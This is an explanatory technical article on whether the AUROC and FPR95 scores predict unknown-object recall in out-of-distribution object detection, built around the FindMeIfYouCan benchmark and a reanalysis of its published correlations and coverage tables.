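# Do AUROC and FPR95 predict how well an object detector finds unknown objects?

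## What do AUROC, FPR95 and unknown recall each measure?

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence. Its developers fix the set of classes before training. For example, BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, has labels for ten classes, such as pedestrian, truck and traffic sign, and a detector trained on it can assign only those labels. If a moose steps in front of the car, the detector can make either of two errors, both potentially dangerous. It may box the moose and label it as one of the ten classes, often with high confidence, or it may not box the moose.

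Researchers call the training classes in-distribution (ID) classes, and an object of any other class an unknown or out-of-distribution (OOD) object. Some methods add a check to the detector that inspects each box and flags those that probably hold an unknown object. Papers mostly rank these methods by AUROC and FPR95, two scores from image classification that measure how well a method separates boxes on familiar images from boxes on unfamiliar ones. Someone deploying the system would probably care more about unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the system both boxes and flags. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that the two scores correlate only moderately with unknown recall. They can diverge from it because the measures are computed from different sets of boxes and objects.

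### From an image to a flagged object

Suppose a detector is given a photo of a giraffe. It was trained on PASCAL-VOC, whose 20 everyday classes include horses, cows and sheep but not giraffes. The detector first produces candidate boxes, usually about a thousand. For each box, it computes one raw number per ID class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The highest probability is the box's confidence.

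Most candidate boxes are junk, so the detector discards every box with confidence below a threshold, $t^*$. Developers usually choose $t^*$ to maximize mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy measure for detectors) on ID data, without considering unknown objects. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) used thresholds of 0.5728 for a PASCAL-VOC detector and 0.4006 for a BDD100K detector.

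Several of the surviving boxes often cover the same object. Faster R-CNN, the detector that most of this literature uses, removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and drops the others that overlap it heavily. YOLOv8 does the same, while RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector, doesn't need this step. The remaining boxes are the detections, and an image can have dozens or none.

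Only at this point does the OOD method come in. It computes an OOD score $S(b)$ for each detection $b$, which should be high for ID objects and low for unknown ones. The oldest baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), simply reuses the confidence:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(b) = \max_j \frac{e^{c_j}}{\sum_m e^{c_m}},$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the logits of the box. The energy score uses $\log \sum_j e^{c_j}$ instead, which keeps the overall size of the logits that softmax divides out. Other methods ignore the logits and measure how far the internal features of the box lie from the features of ID objects. Whatever the score, the method flags a detection as unknown when $S(b)$ falls below an OOD threshold $\tau$. The usual $\tau$ is the value that lets 95% of ID detections pass. A detection that passes keeps its ID label.

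The confidence threshold $t^*$ determines whether the detector keeps a box, and $\tau$ determines whether a kept box counts as known or unknown. With MSP, both thresholds apply to the same confidence score, so the system can flag an unknown object only if its score is high enough to keep the box but lower than the scores of 95% of ID detections.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96, far above $t^*$, so the box was kept. Their method then gave the box a value of 0.002, meaning that only about 0.2% of comparable ID detections looked less familiar. At a cut-off of 0.05, the method flags the giraffe but passes a real horse, which got 0.92.

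If the detector had put no box on the giraffe, the OOD method would have no logits or region features to score, and improving the method would not recover the object. We should expect such misses, because training teaches the detector to find objects of the ID classes and to treat everything else as background.

### The VOS benchmark

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard test for these methods in *VOS*, along with a training method. The ID data are PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K. The OOD data are images from two large general-purpose collections, COCO and OpenImages. The team checked these images by hand to exclude any that contained an object of an ID class, but some ID objects remain. Later papers used the same protocol. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), for instance, reported as its main result a fall in FPR95 from 48.3% to 17.7% on the OpenImages data.

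To compute AUROC and FPR95, researchers run the detector on the ID test images and the OOD images, and compute an OOD score for every detection. They label every detection on an ID image as ID and every detection on an OOD image as OOD, then measure how well the scores separate the two groups. They never compare the detections with the labelled boxes in the images.

The reasoning behind the shortcut is that an OOD image contains no ID object, so any ID label the detector gives there must be wrong, whether the box is on an unknown object or a patch of grass. Montoya and colleagues give the example of a desert scene with camels, in which the detector misses the camels and reports a car that is not there. If the OOD method flags the false car, AUROC and FPR95 improve, and the missed camels affect neither metric.

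On ID images, the shortcut counts every box as ID, even one that mistakes a lamp post for a person or one on an object that belongs to none of the 20 classes. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-set object detection* that many PASCAL-VOC images contain unlabelled objects from COCO's other 60 classes. A method that correctly flags one of these objects as unknown gets a worse score.

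In this setting, AUROC and FPR95 are computed over detections, so an image with five detections counts five times and an image with none does not count. People often call them "image-level" scores, but only the labels are image-level, since every box gets its label from the dataset its image comes from.

The number of boxes can be quite small. The image counts below come from Du and colleagues, and the detection counts come from Lee and colleagues, who ran the benchmark's standard Faster R-CNN.

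| ID data | Source of OOD images | OOD images | Detections on ID images | Detections on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | COCO | 930 | 17,155 | 1,216 |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 1,761 | 17,155 | 2,171 |
| BDD100K | COCO | 1,880 | 206,339 | 2,382 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 1,761 | 206,339 | 1,312 |

The last row has fewer detections than images. The imbalance between 206,339 and 1,312 is not a problem by itself, because AUROC and FPR95 both use shares within each group. But the OOD group has only 1,312 boxes, so one percentage point of FPR95 is about 13 boxes.

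### AUROC and FPR95

Both scores treat ID as the positive class. This takes some getting used to, because a "false positive" is then a detection on an OOD image that passes as known. For any threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{ID detections with } S \ge \tau}{\text{all ID detections}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{OOD-image detections with } S \ge \tau}{\text{all OOD-image detections}}.$$

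TPR and FPR stand for true positive rate and false positive rate. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%:

$$\text{FPR95} = \text{FPR}(\tau_{95}), \quad \text{where } \text{TPR}(\tau_{95}) = 0.95.$$

A lower FPR95 is better. Random scores give an FPR95 of 95%, because the same share of both groups passes the threshold.

AUROC does without a fixed threshold. If $\tau$ sweeps from high to low, the pairs $(\text{FPR}, \text{TPR})$ trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and AUROC is the area under it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark for image classifiers, give the more intuitive reading: it is the probability that a random ID example scores higher than a random OOD example. For detectors, and ignoring ties,

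$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(b_{\text{ID}}) > S(b_{\text{OOD}})\big).$$

Perfect separation gives 100% and random guessing 50%.

Lee and colleagues write both scores in terms of ranks, which makes them easier to compare. Let $u(b)$ be the share of ID detections that score no higher than $b$. A detection with $u = 0.02$ looks stranger than 98% of the ID detections. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[u(b)], \qquad \text{FPR95} = 1 - P_{\text{OOD}}(u(b) \le 0.05).$$

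AUROC is one minus the mean rank of the OOD-image detections among the ID detections, and FPR95 is the share of OOD-image detections that rank above the lowest 5% of ID detections. For example, if three OOD-image detections have ranks 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, their mean rank is 0.24, so AUROC is 76%. Only one of the three is in the lowest 5%, so FPR95 is 67%. If the middle rank fell from 0.10 to 0.04, AUROC would rise by two points to 78%, while FPR95 would drop to 33%.

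Real results show the same pattern. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data and COCO images as OOD data, Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 83.45% and an FPR95 of 70.99% for MSP. On average, a detection on an OOD image outscored only about 17% of the ID detections, but 71% of the detections on OOD images passed as known at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID detections. Their own method had an AUROC of 88.70% and an FPR95 of 47.53%.

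AUROC and FPR95 can rank methods in opposite orders. On the same pairing of datasets, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 51.07% for SAFE and 57.40% for the energy score, which favours SAFE. The AUROCs were 78.61% and 83.55%, which favour energy. Wilson and colleagues argue that FPR95 is more relevant to deployment because a deployed system has to commit to a threshold. That seems right, but it applies only to boxes the detector has already produced. Both rank formulas average over detections, so they don't count unknown objects that have no detection.

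### Unknown recall and the other open-set metrics

The alternative is to start from the labelled unknown objects and check how the detector handled each one. This requires a rule for when a predicted box fits an object. Usually, a box fits if its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's labelled box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

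Montoya and colleagues then distinguish three outcomes for a labelled unknown object:

- A detection fits the object and the OOD method flags it. The object is a true positive, and $TP_U$ is the number of such objects.
- A detection fits the object but passes as an ID class. The object is misclassified, and $FN^M$ counts these.
- No detection fits the object. The detector has ignored it, and $FN^D$ counts these (D for dismissed).

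Together they make up all $N_U = TP_U + FN^M + FN^D$ labelled unknown objects. Unknown recall and the normalised open-set error (nOSE) are shares of that total:

$$R_U = \frac{TP_U}{N_U}, \qquad \text{nOSE} = \frac{FN^M}{N_U}.$$

Adding them gives the share of unknown objects that any detection fits, whatever its label. This share is the coverage $C$:

$$C = R_U + \text{nOSE} = 1 - \frac{FN^D}{N_U}.$$

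With the detector and $t^*$ held fixed, coverage is fixed too, and a better OOD method can only move objects from nOSE to $R_U$.

The distinction between misclassified and ignored objects matters because they need different fixes. The OOD score is at fault when an unknown object is accepted as a horse, while the detector or its confidence threshold is at fault when the object is ignored. Both count as misses in unknown recall, so a value of 10% could come from a detector that boxes nearly everything with a poor OOD score, or from one that boxes very little with a good OOD score. Reporting nOSE as well shows which is the case.

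Unknown precision concerns the flags instead of the objects. If $FP_U$ is the number of flagged detections that fit no labelled unknown object, then

$$P_U = \frac{TP_U}{TP_U + FP_U}.$$

Unknown precision ($P_U$) can be high even when a method is useless. In one test by Montoya and colleagues, Faster R-CNN with the Mahalanobis feature-distance score reached 100% unknown precision but only 0.1% unknown recall, because it flagged almost nothing and the few flags it raised were right. False alarms on ID images also don't lower $P_U$ when it is calculated on OOD images only, as in their benchmark. By construction, about 5% of ID detections set off such an alarm.

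Average precision of unknowns, $AP_U$, combines the two. Sort the flagged detections from most to least confident and go down the list, recording precision $p$ and recall $r$ at each step. $AP_U$ is the area under the resulting curve,

$$AP_U = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

where in practice $p(r)$ is the best precision at any recall of $r$ or more. The curve stops at the recall the system actually reaches, so $AP_U$ can never exceed $R_U$. A system that finds a quarter of the unknown objects has an $AP_U$ of at most 25%, even if every flag is correct.

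Absolute open-set error (AOSE), one of two older measures that still appear in many papers, is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as an ID class, the same quantity as $FN^M$. It grows with the size of the dataset. Ammar and colleagues report an AOSE of 3,712 for a detector called OpenDet on all their test images and 1,536 on the subset that contains only unknown objects. The lower count does not mean that OpenDet handles those images better. Montoya and colleagues introduced nOSE to remove this dependence on dataset size.

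Wilderness impact, the other old measure, compares the detector's precision on known classes without unknown objects ($P_K$) and with them ($P_{K \cup U}$):

$$WI = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1.$$

It needs test data in which known and unknown objects both occur, so it has no use on purely OOD images.

### An example with 100 unknown objects

Suppose a set of OOD images contains 100 labelled unknown objects, and the detector produces 20 detections on these images. Twelve detections each fit a different unknown object, and the other eight sit on background or badly framed fragments. With $\tau$ at the usual 95% setting, the OOD method flags 11 of the 12 that fit an object and seven of the other eight, for a total of 18. The remaining two pass as ID classes.

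| Metric | Count | Out of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 2 detections that pass as ID | 20 detections | 10% |
| Unknown recall $R_U$ | 11 objects boxed and flagged | 100 unknown objects | 11% |
| nOSE | 1 object boxed but passed as ID | 100 unknown objects | 1% |
| Coverage $C$ | 12 objects boxed | 100 unknown objects | 12% |
| Unknown precision $P_U$ | 11 flags that fit an unknown object | 18 flags | 61% |

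An FPR95 of 10% would be excellent on the VOS benchmark, and it means AUROC must be good as well. Eighteen detections have ranks between 0 and 0.05, and the other two have ranks between 0.05 and 1, so the mean rank is between 0.005 and 0.145. By the rank formula, AUROC is therefore between 85.5% and 99.5%. But 88 of the 100 objects never received a box, so even a perfect OOD method would raise unknown recall by only one point, to 12%.

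Two changes to the example show what each metric depends on. If the images contained another 100 unknown objects and the detector detected none of them, unknown recall would halve to 5.5%, but AUROC, FPR95 and $P_U$ would not change. If the images contained only the original 100 objects but the two detections that pass were both well-placed, FPR95 would still be 10%, because it doesn't depend on which two boxes pass. Unknown recall would fall to 10%, nOSE would double to 2%, and $P_U$ would drop to 56%.

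### Where the two sets of metrics came from

AUROC and FPR95 come from research on image classifiers. Yang and colleagues describe the common practice there as taking an entire dataset as ID and several other datasets, with no classes in common with it, as OOD. A classifier gives an answer for every image, so every unknown image receives an OOD score. Du and colleagues applied this design to detection, treating a detected box much as earlier work had treated an image. They note that their framework reduces to classification when the box is the whole image. Because the design scores only detected boxes, it doesn't guarantee that every unknown object gets a score.

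The other metrics come from open-set object detection, which tries to locate unknown objects and label them as unknown, often by adding an "unknown" class to the detector. Ammar and colleagues trace AOSE and wilderness impact to work by Miller and colleagues in 2018 and by Dhamija and colleagues in 2020. The 2020 paper formalized the problem and drew attention to detectors that assign known classes to unknown objects with high confidence. Open-world object detection, a related field that began in 2021 with a system called ORE, also requires the detector to learn the new classes over time. Because both fields aim to find unknown objects, unknown recall was a natural metric to report. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022), for example, lists it alongside wilderness impact and AOSE.

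The two communities worked mostly separately, with different test data and goals. Montoya and colleagues describe an OOD method as a monitor that checks whether the objects a detector reports really belong to ID classes, and they treat any unknown object it finds as a by-product. Du and colleagues had already written in an appendix that their paper does not focus on drawing boxes around unknown objects, and that they aim for every box the system accepts to contain an ID object. They still compared box counts on BDD100K, where their training method produced 25% more boxes on OOD data than the ordinary Faster R-CNN, and 63% more rejected boxes. They gave only these relative figures because the number of ignored objects depends heavily on the confidence threshold and the settings for removing duplicates.

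## How strongly do the scores correlate with unknown recall?

AUROC and FPR95 correlate moderately with unknown recall, according to the only direct measurement so far. In June 2025, Montoya and colleagues correlated the two scores with the open-set metrics across all the experiments in FindMeIfYouCan (FMIYC). The correlations, excluding those with unknown precision, ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value. How informative these figures are depends on the images, detectors and OOD scores used.

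### The images

The team, based at the French atomic energy commission CEA, checked whether the OOD images in the VOS benchmark were free of ID objects. It found people or parts of people in 106 images, dining tables in 142 and other ID classes in four. "Person" and "dining table" are both PASCAL-VOC classes. The benchmark counts a correct "person" box on one of these images as OOD, so a method loses points for accepting it. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) also reports fundamental flaws in the standard benchmarks, affecting up to 13% of the objects in the OOD test sets.

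For PASCAL-VOC, the team removed the offending images and sorted the rest into two groups. The near group contains images of something that resembles an ID class, such as a zebra (horse), a fox (dog), a laptop (television) or a bed (couch), and the far group contains the rest. Forks and spoons are listed both as signs of a dining table and as near objects, so someone had to judge each picture individually. The team then added images from the COCO and OpenImages training sets, taking only candidates without a labelled ID object and checking them by hand for unlabelled ones.

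For BDD100K, they removed only images with people, because "pedestrian" is one of its classes. They then measured how closely each set of images resembled its ID data using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar images get similar vectors. The sets fell into three groups, and the team named the BDD100K group "farther". Separating the COCO and OpenImages images gives six splits (near, far and farther for each source), with 7,767 images in total.

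The name "farther" is a bit misleading because it describes distance from BDD100K, while "near" and "far" describe distance from PASCAL-VOC. The detector's classes and training data therefore also differ between "far" and "farther".

### The detectors and OOD scores

Montoya and colleagues tested four detectors, with one version of each for PASCAL-VOC and one for BDD100K.

| Detector | Main feature | mAP on PASCAL-VOC | mAP on BDD100K |
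|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Proposes regions, then classifies each one | 48.7 | 31.2 |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | Same design, trained with artificial outliers | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Fully convolutional, smallest ("nano") version | 54.7 | 32.2 |
| RT-DETR | Transformer, pre-trained on COCO | 70.4 | 33.3 |

The first two are closely related. RT-DETR differs from them because its pre-training on COCO already included many of the objects that count as unknown here.

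On top of the detectors, the team ran about a dozen OOD scores from four families:

- **Output-based scores** (MSP, energy and GEN) use only the logits or class probabilities of a box. GEN, for instance, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes.
- **Feature-based scores** (k-nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and DDU) take the features from the detector's second-to-last layer and measure how far they lie from the features of training objects.
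- **Mixed scores** (ViM, ASH, DICE and ReAct) use both. ASH and ReAct prune or clip the features before computing the energy score, DICE drops the less important weights of the last layer, and ViM adds a term for the part of the features that training objects rarely use.
- **Latent-space scores**, here a method called LaRD, cut the region of the box out of an earlier layer and compare it with the same layer's output for training objects.

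YOLOv8 has no final linear layer, so the team could not link second-to-last-layer features to each box. YOLOv8 therefore has results only for the three output-based scores and LaRD. The team used the usual 95% setting for $\tau$ for every score.

### The measured correlations

Montoya and colleagues pooled all methods, detectors and splits in one correlation matrix. They describe the correlations between the old and new metrics as significant but moderate, ranging from 0.56 to 0.70. These are absolute values, since AUROC should rise with unknown recall and FPR95 should fall.

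The paper's appendix lists AUROC, FPR95 and unknown recall for the individual experiments, so readers can check the published range of correlations. Matching the tables row by row gives 220 distinct results with all three numbers. Recalculating from these rounded entries gives a Pearson correlation with unknown recall of about 0.62 for AUROC and about −0.69 for FPR95. (A Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, with 1 or −1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relationship.) Both values fall within the published range.

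Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a straight-line fit accounts for. For the published range, that share is 31% to 49%, so AUROC or FPR95 leaves at least half of the variation in the open-set metrics unexplained. Across the 220 results, the best straight-line prediction of unknown recall from FPR95 is typically off by about five percentage points, nearly as much as the average recall of just under 6%.

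Most people use these scores to decide which of two methods is better. If both quantities followed a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the result with the better score would also have the higher unknown recall with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin |r|}{\pi}.$$

For correlations of 0.56 and 0.70, this gives 69% and 75%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These percentages are only a rough guide, because dozens of results have unknown recall at or near zero, which makes its distribution far from normal. They also describe two results picked at random from the whole pool, which may involve different detectors and different images.

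Two results with Faster R-CNN show that a higher AUROC can come with a lower unknown recall. With the detector trained on PASCAL-VOC and tested on the near COCO images, the GEN score had an AUROC of 87.4% and an unknown recall of 26.1%. With the detector trained on BDD100K and tested on the farther OpenImages pictures, LaRD had an AUROC of 97.7% but an unknown recall of 3.4%, mainly because the detector had put a well-fitting box on very few of the unknown objects.

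The team found no correlation between unknown precision, $P_U$, and either AUROC or FPR95. Some individual results suggest why. RT-DETR with the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.7% on the farther OpenImages split but an unknown precision of only 12.4%. It flagged nearly every detection as unknown, and most of the flagged boxes didn't match a labelled object. On the near COCO images, the same detector with DICE had an AUROC of only 63.4% but an unknown precision of 100%, because it flagged few detections and all of them happened to be right.

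Montoya and colleagues call unknown precision "orthogonal" to the old metrics. That's a bit strong for a coefficient pooled across splits, because precision differs a lot between splits and pooling them could hide a relationship that exists within each one.

The authors write that AUROC and FPR95 can indicate how well a method finds unknown objects, but that the correlations are low enough for the new metrics to add information. The main text sounds more negative. There, the authors remark on how unrelated the two sets of metrics may seem, based on charts that average over detectors within each family of methods. This averaging can hide a relationship that shows up in the individual results. The appendix gives the better summary: a method with a terrible FPR95 is unlikely to find many unknown objects, but a method with a good FPR95 may or may not find them.

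### How solid is the estimate?

The paper doesn't specify whether its coefficients are Pearson or Spearman correlations. Spearman compares ranks instead of values, so it would be more relevant to a field that mostly ranks methods. It also handles curved relationships better, and the relationship here is probably curved because unknown recall can't go below zero however bad the score gets. If so, Pearson would understate how consistently the two move together. The recalculated Pearson values fit the published range, which makes Pearson plausible but doesn't rule out Spearman.

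A more awkward problem is that the tables for the old and new metrics don't seem to use the same OOD threshold. Take RT-DETR trained on BDD100K, with the GEN score, on the farther COCO images. Its FPR95 is 67.9%, so about 32% of the detections on those images should fall below the threshold and raise a flag. Now consider the open-set metrics, counting per 100 labelled unknown objects:

- Unknown recall is 0.7% and nOSE is 27.9%, so detections fit 28.6 of the objects. There must be roughly that many detections or more.
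- Unknown precision is 54.2%, so 0.7 correct flags imply about 1.3 flags in total.
- At most, then, the method flagged $1.3 / 28.6 \approx 4.5\%$ of the detections, nowhere near 32%.

The team may have set the threshold on different ID detections in the two cases. Whatever the cause, the mismatch adds noise, which usually pulls a correlation toward zero. With matching thresholds, FPR95 would probably correlate somewhat more strongly with unknown recall than it does in the published figures.

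Some results also have no clear match across the metrics. The k-nearest-neighbours score has 18 results for unknown recall but none for AUROC or FPR95. For YOLOv8 on BDD100K, one table has a Mahalanobis row where the other has LaRD. These may well be the same method under two names, since the paper says that the ordinary Mahalanobis score doesn't work with YOLOv8. The LaRD rows in the AUROC tables show the best of up to three variants, and it isn't clear that the same variant produced the unknown recall.

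Some results are also counted twice. Faster R-CNN trained with VOS and scored by energy appears with identical numbers in the tables for both versions of Faster R-CNN, which repeats six results, one for each split. The table below shows how much these choices affect the recalculated correlations.

| Results included | Number | AUROC and $R_U$ | FPR95 and $R_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matching rows | 226 | 0.62 | −0.68 |
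| Without the repeated VOS rows | 220 | 0.62 | −0.69 |
| Also treating the two YOLOv8 rows as one method | 222 | 0.61 | −0.67 |
| Distinct results without RT-DETR | 154 | 0.50 | −0.48 |

The duplicates and the naming problem hardly change the correlation. Including the missing nearest-neighbour results might raise it a little, because on RT-DETR the nearest-neighbour score has nearly the same unknown recall as the Mahalanobis distance, which does very well on AUROC and FPR95.

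Without RT-DETR's 66 results, AUROC and FPR95 account for only about a quarter of the variance in unknown recall. Those results fall into two clusters. Energy and ReAct flagged almost no unknown objects on any split and had FPR95 values above 90%, while the Mahalanobis and DDU scores had far lower FPR95 values and found more than 20% of the unknown objects on three of the six splits. Two clusters this far apart will produce a strong correlation almost regardless of the variation within each one. The "moderate" correlation therefore depends largely on RT-DETR, the one detector that had already been exposed to many of the unknown classes.

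A correlation gets stronger when the sample includes methods that fail completely, because almost any metric separates them from working ones. Papers in this field usually compare a new method with a few strong competitors whose scores differ by several points, and the correlation within such a group could be much weaker than 0.56. But pooling also mixes detectors that box very different shares of the unknown objects. This adds scatter that weakens the correlation and wouldn't exist in a comparison on one detector and one set of images. The published figure doesn't separate these two effects.

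Montoya and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the 220 results were independent, the standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.62 would run from 0.53 to 0.70. But they aren't independent, because a dozen scores may share the same detector, boxes and images, so a quirk of one split affects all of them. There are only 24 pairings of a detector with a split. If each pairing contributed about as much information as one independent result, the interval would be roughly 0.29 to 0.82. The right interval is probably between these two in width. It seems safe to say that the correlation in this pool is positive for AUROC and negative for FPR95, and that neither is close to perfect.

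A replication with other detectors would help more than any reanalysis, but there doesn't seem to be one as of December 2026. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference either, and Lee and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in November 2026. They evaluated their own method with AUROC, FPR95 and its false-alarm rate on ID boxes, and didn't measure unknown recall. The benchmark's code is public, in CEA-LIST's *FMIYC_OOD-OD_Benchmark* repository, but around January 2026 the repository had two stars and no forks, which suggests that few outsiders had built on it.

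### Why image classification is different

For an image classifier, the question hardly comes up. Every unknown image gets an OOD score, so the share that the method flags at the usual threshold is

$$R_U = 1 - \text{FPR95},$$

and the correlation between the two is exactly −1.

For an object detector, the corresponding equation is

$$R_U = C \times q,$$

where $C$ is the coverage and $q$ is the share of boxed unknown objects that the method flags. FPR95 comes close to $1 - q$ only if the method treats boxes on unknown objects much like boxes on background, because it counts both kinds. And neither FPR95 nor AUROC contains $C$. Researchers who took the two scores over from classification kept the formulas but lost the identity that had made FPR95 a measure of recall.

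*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports a strong correlation between classification methods' results on two tasks. In OOD detection, the unknown images come from a different dataset, while in open-set recognition they come from classes held back from training, often within the same dataset. Open-set recognition is the classification counterpart of open-set object detection, so this finding could easily make readers too confident that OOD scores and open-set metrics agree just as well for detectors.

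The researchers trained small classifiers, using CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) for the OOD tests and subsets of several datasets for the open-set tests. They measured AUROC on six OOD datasets and four open-set tasks, averaging over five runs. With ordinary training, three scoring methods ranked in the same order on both kinds of test. The energy score had an average AUROC of 94.5% on OOD detection and 90.3% on open-set recognition. MSP had 93.4% and 88.9%, and a method combining the largest logit with a feature-based score called SHE had 81.8% and 77.6%.

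Even there, the agreement has exceptions. GODIN had the best OOD average with ordinary training, 97.2%, but its open-set average of 86.2% was below that of plain MSP. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on real examples of unfamiliar images, performed extremely well on the small OOD datasets but poorly on larger ones. A correlation measured on one set of benchmarks can weaken on another, so the correlation on FMIYC's six splits may also weaken on other data.

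More importantly, Wang and colleagues used AUROC for both tasks, and each image received a single score in each task. Their result shows that a method that separates one kind of unfamiliar image well tends to separate another kind well too. The classifier never had to find an object in the image, so we can't infer from this result whether methods that separate well also localise well.

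## Why can a detector score well and still miss most unknown objects?

An OOD method can flag an unknown object only if the detector has already put a box on it. In FMIYC, the detectors boxed at most about half of the labelled unknown objects, and often far fewer. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well the method sorts the boxes the detector produced, so they can be close to perfect while the system misses nearly every unknown object.

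### Coverage limits unknown recall

Since $R_U + \text{nOSE} = C$, unknown recall can't exceed coverage, however good the OOD score is.

Montoya and colleagues don't report coverage, but it is the sum of unknown recall and nOSE, which their appendix tables list for every detector and split. The table here gives a range when that sum differs between OOD scores.

| OOD images | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with VOS | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
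|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 40–45% | 44–50% | 43–47% | 24% |
| OpenImages, near | 33–35% | 34–37% | 34–36% | 31–32% |
| COCO, far | 20–21% | 21–23% | 24–26% | 7–8% |
| OpenImages, far | 12–13% | 13–14% | 16–18% | 16% |
| COCO, farther | 5% | 6–7% | 5–6% | 25–29% |
| OpenImages, farther | 4% | 6–7% | 5% | 15–21% |

On the farther images, every detector except RT-DETR failed to draw a well-fitting box around at least 93% of the unknown objects, so no OOD score could have found those objects.

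A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily cover more unknown objects. RT-DETR has by far the highest mAP on PASCAL-VOC but the lowest coverage on the near and far COCO images. A speculative explanation is that pre-training on COCO may have trained it to distinguish zebras from horses, so after fine-tuning it doesn't draw boxes around zebras. With BDD100K as ID data, however, the same architecture has the highest coverage of the four.

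By definition, the sum should be identical for all OOD scores on the same detector and images. It nearly is on RT-DETR with the near COCO images, where all 12 scores give 23.6% to 23.8%, although their unknown recall ranges from 0% to 23%. On Faster R-CNN with the same images, the sum falls from 44.8% for the Mahalanobis score, which flags almost nothing, to 40.4% for GEN, which flags the most unknown objects. Relative to its size, the sum varies most on RT-DETR with the farther OpenImages images, where it falls from about 21% to 15%.

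Double counting could explain these gaps, which are too large to come from rounding. Duplicate removal usually works within one class, so a zebra can end up with one box labelled "horse" and another labelled "cow". If the published nOSE counts boxes instead of objects, this zebra adds two errors when the method flags neither box, but only one success when it flags both. The sum of errors and successes would then shrink as a method flags more, which is broadly what the tables show. If this explanation is right, the lowest figure in each range is closest to the true coverage.

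### Images without any detection

Many OOD images have no detections. In the original VOS benchmark, Montoya and colleagues found that an ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC kept no box on 27% of the OpenImages images and 36% of the COCO images. For a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, the shares were 59% and 45%. VOS training lowered all four shares by three to six points, with the lowest at 24%.

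In the worst case, the AUROC and FPR95 published for the ordinary Faster R-CNN therefore rest on only about 40% of the images.

These empty images account for only part of the problem. Suppose that unknown objects are spread evenly over the OpenImages pictures. The 41% of pictures with at least one detection then hold 41% of the unknown objects, but the detector covers only about 4% of the total. Even where it found something, it put a well-fitting box on only about one unknown object in ten. (This is a rough figure, because the coverage comes from FMIYC's slightly smaller set of images.)

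Newer methods have the same gap. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses a large pre-trained model to check the labels assigned by Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. It reports AUROCs between 94.6% and 98.5% on the four standard pairings of datasets, with FPR95 between 4.6% and 16.5%. However, the detector predicted no object in 37% to 76% of the OOD images, so the method had nothing to check in them. The paper mentions this as an advantage for running time, since the checking model can skip its detection stage on those images, though it still has to encode each one. The main AUROC results use only the first 400 images of each OOD dataset, so they may not cover exactly the same images as the 37% to 76% figures.

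### From FPR95 to unknown recall

Unknown recall is $C \times q$, where $q$ is the share of covered unknown objects that the method flags. FPR95 is related to $q$, but it also depends on boxes that don't fit any unknown object. Let $w$ be the share of detections on OOD images that fit a labelled unknown object, and let $b$ be the share of the other detections that the method flags. If each covered object has one box, then

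$$1 - \text{FPR95} = wq + (1-w)b.$$

If the method flags well-placed and badly placed boxes at the same rate, then $q = b$ and

$$R_U \approx C \times (1 - \text{FPR95}).$$

Otherwise, the approximation is off by

$$R_U - C(1 - \text{FPR95}) = C(1-w)(q-b).$$

The error is small when nearly all boxes fit an object ($w$ close to 1) or when the method flags well-placed and badly placed boxes at about the same rate. It can be large relative to $R_U$ when most boxes are badly placed and the method flags them at a different rate from the well-placed ones.

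We can estimate $w$ from a method that flags almost every detection, because its unknown precision is then roughly the share of all detections that fit an object. The Mahalanobis score on RT-DETR is close to such a method. Its FPR95 implies that it flagged 89% of the detections on the near COCO images, with a precision of 94%, and 99% on the farther OpenImages pictures, with a precision of 12%. So nearly all boxes on the near images fit a labelled unknown object, but only about one in eight did on the farther images. On the farther images, FPR95 therefore mostly measures how well a method flags boxes on background, on badly framed objects or on objects that nobody labelled.

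The table below applies the approximation to the published results. Montoya and colleagues don't make this calculation. Coverage in each row is the sum of unknown recall and nOSE for that score.

| Detector and OOD images | OOD score | FPR95 | Coverage | Predicted $R_U$ | Measured $R_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO near | ViM | 85.5% | 44.6% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO near | DICE | 62.0% | 42.9% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
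| Faster R-CNN, COCO near | GEN | 44.8% | 40.4% | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO near | MSP | 88.3% | 43.7% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
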